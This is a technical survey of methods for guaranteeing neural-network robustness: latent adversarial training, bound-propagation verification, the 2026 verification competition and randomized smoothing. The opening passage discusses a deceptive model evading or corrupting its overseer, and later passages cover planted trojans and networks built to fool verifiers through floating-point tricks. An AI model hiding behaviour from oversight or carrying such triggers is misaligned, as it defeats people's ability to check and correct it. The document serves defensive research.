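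This works only if the opponent can find a suitable description of any bad behaviour and a well-behaved model can avoid the penalty. A description such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" would be unfair, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Multiplying by the probability that the input occurs gives such far-fetched descriptions less weight.

The overseer's job is much harder because it has to understand the model's internals well enough to predict behaviour it cannot observe, even if the model is trying to hide that behaviour. Hubinger would build the overseer from the model itself, with human help, so a deceptive model could corrupt its own oversight. One possible safeguard is to use an older version of the model that people already trust, as long as it can still understand the new one. The essay sets out the conditions for the scheme to succeed,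 many of which depend on transparency tools that a deceptive model cannot fool.

### Altering activations instead of inputs

Christiano also suggested letting the opponent change part of the model's internal computation. Latent adversarial training does this by altering activations. Let $e$ be the model's early layers, which turn an input into activations, and $g$ the later layers, which turn those activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use an objective that in this notation is

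$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(e(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that $\delta$ is applied to the model's activations instead of its input. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must compute somewhere whether it has seen them. In principle, an adversary could alter the activations that carry the result and trigger the bad behaviour without knowing the factors. Searching over activations also avoids the difficulty of searching over text, because activations are numbers that can be changed in tiny steps.

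*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives the settings for one such training run on language models. In each round, the opponent takes eight steps to find harmful changes to the activations at four depths in the network, and the program then updates the model twice. The run lasts only 60 rounds and trains added weights equal to about 2.1% of the model's parameters.

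If the alterations are too small, the opponent may never reach the dangerous activations, but if they are too large, the opponent can make any model fail. Many altered activations also correspond to no real input, so the model may learn to withstand situations that cannot occur. The search is still imperfect, so finding no failure gives no guarantee here either.

Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that parts of these networks remained vulnerable after ordinary adversarial training, and describes a way to train the inner layers to be more robust. Casper and colleagues tested whether the method also protects against failures that developers have not foreseen. They planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained the models further without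 showing them the triggers.

The researchers tested a photograph classifier on 18 kinds of attack that were absent from its training, and measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. Latent training improved this trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by an added patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

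Casper and colleagues also tried the method on Redwood's injury data. Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was only 1.1% on the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written and 1.0% on trojans. They chose which layer to alter by trying several and looking for good accuracy and robustness. Developers who don't know what failure they are guarding against would have less information for making this choice.

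Later versions aim the alterations more precisely or need less computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version from 2024, in which the opponent steers the activations towards a particular harmful behaviour instead of raising the loss in general, but developers have to name that behaviour in advance. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and computation when the search for attacks uses a smaller copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons.

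In Casper and colleagues' experiments with a language model that contained trojans, both ordinary and latent adversarial training, with some settings, made the model more likely to respond to a trigger that was absent from the training data. A developer who did not know about the trojan would have had no reason to test for this.

Christiano had warned of a related danger in using transparency tools to find failures and then training those failures away. Many rounds of this may remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that unless developers had great faith in their methods, they should treat the discovery of even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project before continuing.

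## Proving limits on a network's outputs

A search can miss the worst input however long it runs. A verifier avoids this by considering a whole set of inputs at once. It calculates limits on the network's outputs for that set, then checks whether any output within those limits would be a failure. If none would, the network cannot fail on any input in the set, tested or not.

### Enclosing every output

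A classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. Write $z_y(x)$ for the score of the right label and $z_j(x)$ for the score of some other label $j$. The difference between them is the margin:

$$m_j(x)=z_y(x)-z_j(x)$$

The classifier is right when every margin is positive. A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that someone wants to prove. For image classifiers it is usually that the margins stay positive for every image within a perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of a given photograph:

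$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} m_j(x')>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne y$$

The distance here, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon=8/255$, each value can move up or down by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions. That number has 3,780 digits, which is far too many versions to check one at a time.

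The verifier therefore calculates an enclosure, a simple shape that contains every output the network can produce from those images, and usually other outputs too. If the margins are positive throughout the enclosure, they are positive for the real outputs, and the calculation is a certificate, a checkable proof that the decision cannot change within the radius. If a margin is negative somewhere in the enclosure, the network may fail on an image within the radius, or the enclosure may just be too big.

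*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports as true everything that is true. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. The paper notes that an ordinary attack is complete if it answers "robust" whenever it finds no failure, since a truly robust input has no failures to find. Such an answer is weak evidence of robustness, as shown by the Go defences that failed against new attackers.

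A worst-case guarantee requires a sound verifier, because an unsound one can certify an input that fails. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only leaves some robust inputs without a certificate. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), also distinguishes deterministic verifiers, the subject of this section, from probabilistic ones, whose certificates have a small stated chance of being wrong.

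### Intervals and lines

Most verifiers are built for ReLU networks. Each layer of these networks computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes each result through the function $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to enclose the outputs. It gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit, starting from the pixels. For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, the lower limit combines the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest inputs where it is negative:

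$$\underline z=\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,\underline x_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,\overline x_i+b$$

The upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits for the next layer.

For a single weighted sum, these limits are exact. They allow for the same shift, $\epsilon mn$, that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated for an attacker who moves every pixel in the worst direction. From the next layer on, the limits can be too loose, because IBP combines the worst values of all the neurons even if no single image could produce those values together.

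A network with one input shows the problem:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+1)-\text{ReLU}(x),\qquad 0\le x\le1$$

Neither ReLU receives a negative input here, so $f(x)=(x+1)-x=1$ for every $x$. IBP bounds $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ within $[1,2]$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ within $[0,1]$, which bounds their difference within $[0,2]$. The difference could be 0 only if $x$ were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

Linear relaxation gives each neuron upper and lower limits that are linear functions of the input $x$, instead of two numbers. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line until the limits depend only on the input. In the example both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so CROWN gets $(x+1)-x$, the $x$ cancels, and both limits are exactly 1.

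Things are harder when a ReLU is uncertain, meaning that its input can be either negative or positive. If the input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, CROWN uses one line below the ReLU and one above:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The tightest convex shape around the ReLU's graph on this range is a triangle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why replacing the ReLU with this triangle is sound. The triangle contains every point on the ReLU's graph over this range, and linear layers preserve that containment, so if the relaxed network's margins are positive, the original network's margins are too.

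Widening the example to $-2\le x\le2$ makes both ReLUs uncertain. The true value of $f$ is now 0 up to $x=-1$, rises to 1 at $x=0$ and stays there. To find a lower limit, CROWN puts the lower line in place of $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ and the upper line in place of $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which has a minus sign:

$$f(x)\ \ge\ \alpha(x+1)-\frac{x+2}{2}$$

Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, but the choice of slope affects how tight the limit is. A slope of 0 gives $-2$, a slope of 1 gives $-1$, and a slope of ½ gives $-0.5$, the best available. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

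### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification is that $f(x)>-0.25$ for every $x$ between $-2$ and 2. This is true, since $f$ never goes below 0, but a lower limit of $-0.5$ doesn't prove it. Branch and bound addresses this by splitting an uncertain ReLU into its two cases and bounding each separately.

If $x\ge0$, then $\text{ReLU}(x)=x$. This also settles the other ReLU, because $x+1$ must be positive, so $f$ is exactly 1. If $x\le0$, then $\text{ReLU}(x)=0$ and $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+1)$, which has a lower limit of 0. Both limits are above $-0.25$ and the two cases cover every $x$, so the proof is complete.

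| Method | Limits for $0\le x\le1$ | Limits for $-2\le x\le2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | exactly 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| True range | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |

The split replaced the triangle around one ReLU with an exact line. It also narrowed the range of $x$, which tightened the limits on the other ReLU.

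When a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again. It also tries actual inputs and stops if one violates the specification. Once it has fixed every ReLU in a case, the network is linear there, and linear programming can decide the case exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

Splitting can take a long time, because $k$ uncertain ReLUs can produce $2^k$ cases, which is about a billion for 30 ReLUs and about $10^{30}$ for 100. In practice a verifier proves many cases without splitting them further, so good initial bounds and a good choice of what to split save a lot of work. If the network has only a few inputs, splitting their ranges can work better than splitting ReLUs.

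The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for extra adjustable terms that include the conditions from earlier splits, such as "this neuron's input is negative", in the linear bounds. The verifier can process many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

### How hard exact verification is

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network. But a method that always found the answer in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time too.

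One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns 3-SAT problems into networks with one hidden layer. A simple construction of this kind represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause above fails only when $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, so $\text{ReLU}(b-a-c)$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each clause has a term like this. One output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

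The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network has a second output, $y_2$, to rule these out. It sums $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, over all the variables. An input with $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$ is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and proving that no such input exists proves that the puzzle has no solution.

Approximate verification is also hard. According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius unless P = NP.

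These results concern ReLU networks as a class, including ones built to encode puzzles, so they don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables. There are also fast specialised algorithms for some families of network.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs are uncertain, which makes the same specification harder to prove. Because the difficulty depends partly on how a network computes its outputs, developers can try to train networks that are easy to verify.

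### Putting the bound into training

Where adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds, certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For each training image, IBP calculates a lower limit $\underline m_j$ on every margin, and the program computes the loss as if all those limits were the real margins:

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \ell_{\text{worst}}\ \le\ \ell_{\text{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big)$$

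With one rival label and a margin limit of $-2$, this loss is 2.13. Raising the limit to $+2$ reduces the loss to 0.13 and certifies the image. The program can calculate how each weight affects the limits, so it can train the network in the usual way.

Networks trained with tighter bounds usually turn out worse than those trained with IBP, even though tighter bounds ought to give a more accurate training signal. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds. IBP's bounds change continuously as the weights change. In CROWN, by contrast, a common rule sets the lower line's slope to 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the loss jump. The gradient is then a poor guide to adjusting the weights.

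Training also changes the network that the bounds apply to. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that IBP training produces networks on which IBP's intervals are fairly tight. The intervals are loose on an ordinary network, but they can be tighter after IBP training because that training works to narrow them.

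The price is accuracy, because a network with narrow intervals is less free to fit the data. Recent methods therefore mix the two losses:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\kappa\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}$$

The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so training alone no longer proves anything. A branch-and-bound verifier provides the proof afterwards by checking the finished network. A very small weight on IBP can be enough. Melis and colleagues tried values of $\kappa$ from 0.0005 to 0.05 on one dataset. Lowering $\kappa$ improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. It also increased the share of images they could certify, up to a point, after which that share fell sharply.

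Two methods from 2026 add a teacher network that has had only adversarial training. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it learns to imitate the teacher's output probabilities on clean images, even when its own input is under attack.

The next table gives three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and the verifier certifies at the stated radius. All radii are $\ell_\infty$ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

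| Dataset | Radius | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 labels) | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| | 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| | 2/255 | Adversarial only | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
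| | 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| | 8/255 | Adversarial only | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| | 1/255 | Adversarial only | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| | 1/255 | Adversarial only | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

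The rows for adversarial training alone come from De Palma, who certified only the first 500 test images for those rows because the calculation was slow. The CC-Dist rows are averages over six runs.

A network's true accuracy against the worst alteration lies between its certified and attacked accuracy. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these differ by less than one percentage point. A better verifier could hardly improve the result, because the network does fail on nearly two-thirds of the images. For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the true figure could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. This network may be more robust than any certified network in the table, but a verifier with ten minutes per image could rarely prove its robustness.

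SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change as its input changes, does better than the ReLU networks at the larger radius. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 40.4%, according to Melis and colleagues. At 2/255 it was only 56.9%, well below that of the ReLU networks.

Verification time is becoming a limit for certified networks too. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them with a mixed loss and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per test image. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, one reached 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, slightly ahead of both methods in the table. A wider version reached 85.4% clean accuracy but 60.3% certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. If all of those images were robust, the network's true robust accuracy would be 74.6%.

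### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. They scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark, a group of related instances, gets 100.

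α,β-CROWN won both in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and these were the four best tools:

| Tool | Score | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
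| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances, gave one incorrect result and left 208 unsolved. It also solved all 245 instances in a second track. AI wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

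Network size is a poor guide to which instances remained unsolved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
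| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the largest network, VGG16, though some of these instances allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but accounted for 77 of the 208 unsolved instances, even though their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Transformers multiply activations together and use other functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The designers had also removed most of the easy instances from this benchmark, as they had for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so these success rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary test images.

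Language models are also transformers, but far larger. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers. In SafeNLP, the benchmark closest to language, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a tiny classifier that takes that list as input, not the language model itself. Even then, the two best tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 specifications, although the classifiers had been adversarially trained.

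The zeros for incorrect results in the table are weak evidence that the tools' proofs are correct. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, bases its conclusions on sampling, and its author describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". It reported 204 specifications as proved but received only two penalties.

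The vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness. A tool called ACT reported all 200 specifications as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The designers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, so a program that answered "proved" every time could have scored just as well. ACT may have proved all 200, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

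SoundnessBench is an attempt to fix this. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed it with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result came on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so that result may not have been a false proof. They would eventually like every claim that a specification holds to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

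### Proofs about real numbers

Even a flawless proof usually concerns an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. The program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. As a result, the order of a sum can change its answer. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision, with rounding downwards:

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

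In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ has no effect, because the exact result needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Rounding of this kind means that the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. A graphics processor splits long sums among parallel units and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

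Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting limits are valid for the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs the network also rounds, so its output can still fall outside them. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not fix this, because it would only give more precise limits for the exact network.

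Rounding can break a function's mathematical properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that relies on this property therefore does not hold for the 32-bit code.

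In an ordinary network, the differences between exact and floating-point arithmetic are tiny and matter mainly when a margin is close to zero, but the network's designer can make them as large as they like. In exact arithmetic $s = 2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 1, but in single precision it comes out as 0. A malicious designer could add a large multiple of $1-s$ to the score of a wrong label. This adds nothing in exact arithmetic, so the network appears harmless under verification, but in single precision it changes the label on almost any input. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way and then misbehave, and these networks misled every verifier in the tests.

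The gap also appears in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so under the rules one tool could correctly prove a specification that another correctly refuted. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed reference program. If the program's output missed a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, they still gave points to the tool that submitted the counterexample, but didn't penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

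Tools that give contradictory answers can both score under this rule, and this seems to have happened at least once. On a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one instance was therefore reported as both proved and refuted, and no tool lost points for it.

To close the gap, a verifier would have to cover the actual program, including its number format and every order in which the hardware might add numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that this is computationally much harder than verifying the idealised network. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can include. A developer who uses it has to run the network in the same arithmetic as the proof.

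## Certificates from random noise

A deterministic verifier has to carry its bounds through every layer of a network, so it scales poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and return the most common answer. An attacker's small change to the input can flip the original classifier's answer, but it has little effect on the distribution of noisy copies, and therefore on the share of votes each answer gets.

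### The theorem and why it holds

Let $f$ be the original classifier, called the base classifier. Let $\eta$ be the noise, which adds to each pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label $c$ that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

Call this label $A$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on its probability and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label, with $p_A$ the larger of the two. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ still returns $A$ after any change $\delta$ to the input with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

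$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the $\ell_2$ length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$.

With only two labels, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ gives the label $A$ to 99% of noisy copies, the radius is $0.5\times2.33\approx1.16$. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move one value across its whole range, or each of 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

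The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known facts. Suppose $f$ gives the wrong label to 1% of the noisy copies of $x$, and nobody knows which ones. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Points far out in the direction of $\delta$ become more common and points on the other side become rarer, and the ratio depends only on how far out a point lies in that direction. The worst classifier therefore puts all its wrong answers beyond a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations out in the direction of $\delta$. Moving the cloud towards the boundary lowers the share of copies labelled $A$ to

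$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this share from 99% to 63%, so $A$ is still the majority label. A change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. For any other classifier that assigns $A$ to 99% of the copies, a change of the same length leaves the share at least as high.

The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it holds for a network of any size or design. It is also tight. Since $f$ could have the flat boundary, nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

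### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. To certify one image, the procedure in Cohen and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its guess for $A$.
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first copies would flatter the label that happened to win.
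3. It converts the count into a lower bound on $p_A$ with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. The error level $\alpha$, usually 0.001, is the largest allowed chance that this bound is too high.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, it returns the label with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label $A$, the lower bound is about 98.9% and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 1.14. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the radius falls to 0.99.

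Prediction without a certificate takes far fewer copies. The program compares the two most common labels and returns the more common one only if a fair coin would rarely give such a lopsided split. Otherwise it abstains. At an error level of 0.001, 11 copies are enough if they all get the same label. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, Cohen's classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate.

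An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly shorter than $R$ can't make another label win, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from $g$ but doesn't guarantee that the program will answer. A program that sorts photographs can pass the hard ones to a person, but a self-driving car at high speed may have no safe way to abstain.

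### The limits of finite sampling

Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, this does not prove that $p_A=1$. As with a test run without failures, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The radius therefore cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$, even for a classifier that never changes its answer.

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ ($\alpha=0.001$) | Largest radius | Largest radius at $\sigma=0.5$ |
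|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each certificate can also be wrong, with probability up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a million certificates could include 1,000 false ones. A false certificate overstates the radius, but it does harm only if someone relies on it and an input inside the stated radius causes a failure.

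*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival deterministic method, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes far more samples. The first point is reasonable for catastrophic failures, but the second overstates how many more samples are needed. When all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, lowering the allowed rate $\alpha$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-11}$ reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.48σ. Keeping the original radius would take about 3.7 times as many copies. At the lower $\alpha$, a billion certificates would have at most a 1% chance of including a false one.

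Ordinary testing took about $3\times10^{11}$ tests to show that a failure probability is this low. Smoothing takes much less computation because the developer generates the noise and knows its distribution. Sampling error comes only from an unlucky set of noisy copies, and the probability of drawing such a set falls exponentially with the number of copies.

The developer must also lower the error level for predictions. A valid certificate describes $g$, but the deployed program only estimates $g$'s answer from a few copies. At an error level of 0.001, the program could return a label different from $g$'s up to once in 1,000 uses, and an attacker can make this more likely by pushing the vote towards a tie. An error level of $10^{-11}$ requires at least 38 copies if the vote is unanimous, and more if it is closer.

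### Radius against accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p_A$, but it also hides more of the image. Recent methods reduce this problem by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The theorem still applies, because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as $f$.

No single noise level suits every radius, so Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a level for each image. This is valid only if an attacker cannot change the choice, so they also smooth and certify the program that makes it. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates share the error level. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, propose HyCAS, which limits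 how fast the network's outputs can change and adds randomness inside its layers.

The next two tables give certified accuracy at several $\ell_2$ radii. The figures for denoised and dual smoothing come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 copies per image.

| CIFAR-10 | Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
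| | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Dual smoothing | Chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 85.4% | 56.7% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 8.5% |

| ImageNet | Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
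| Dual smoothing | Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| HyCAS | 0.5 | 69.2% | 53.9% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 24.8% |

The zeros for denoised smoothing come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.80 at a noise level of 0.25 and 1.60 at a noise level of 0.5.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Denoised smoothing reached 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii. Dual smoothing avoids the sudden drop to zero, but on ImageNet a fixed noise level of 0.5 does better at every radius from 0.5 to 1.5. Dual smoothing also takes about 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.

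Dhar and colleagues' ImageNet comparisons need some caution. They list plain smoothing at 48.7% for radius 0.25 and zero for radius 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues had reported 49% for radius 0.5. Dhar's other plain-smoothing figures also match Cohen's at twice the radius, so the figures may be in the wrong columns.

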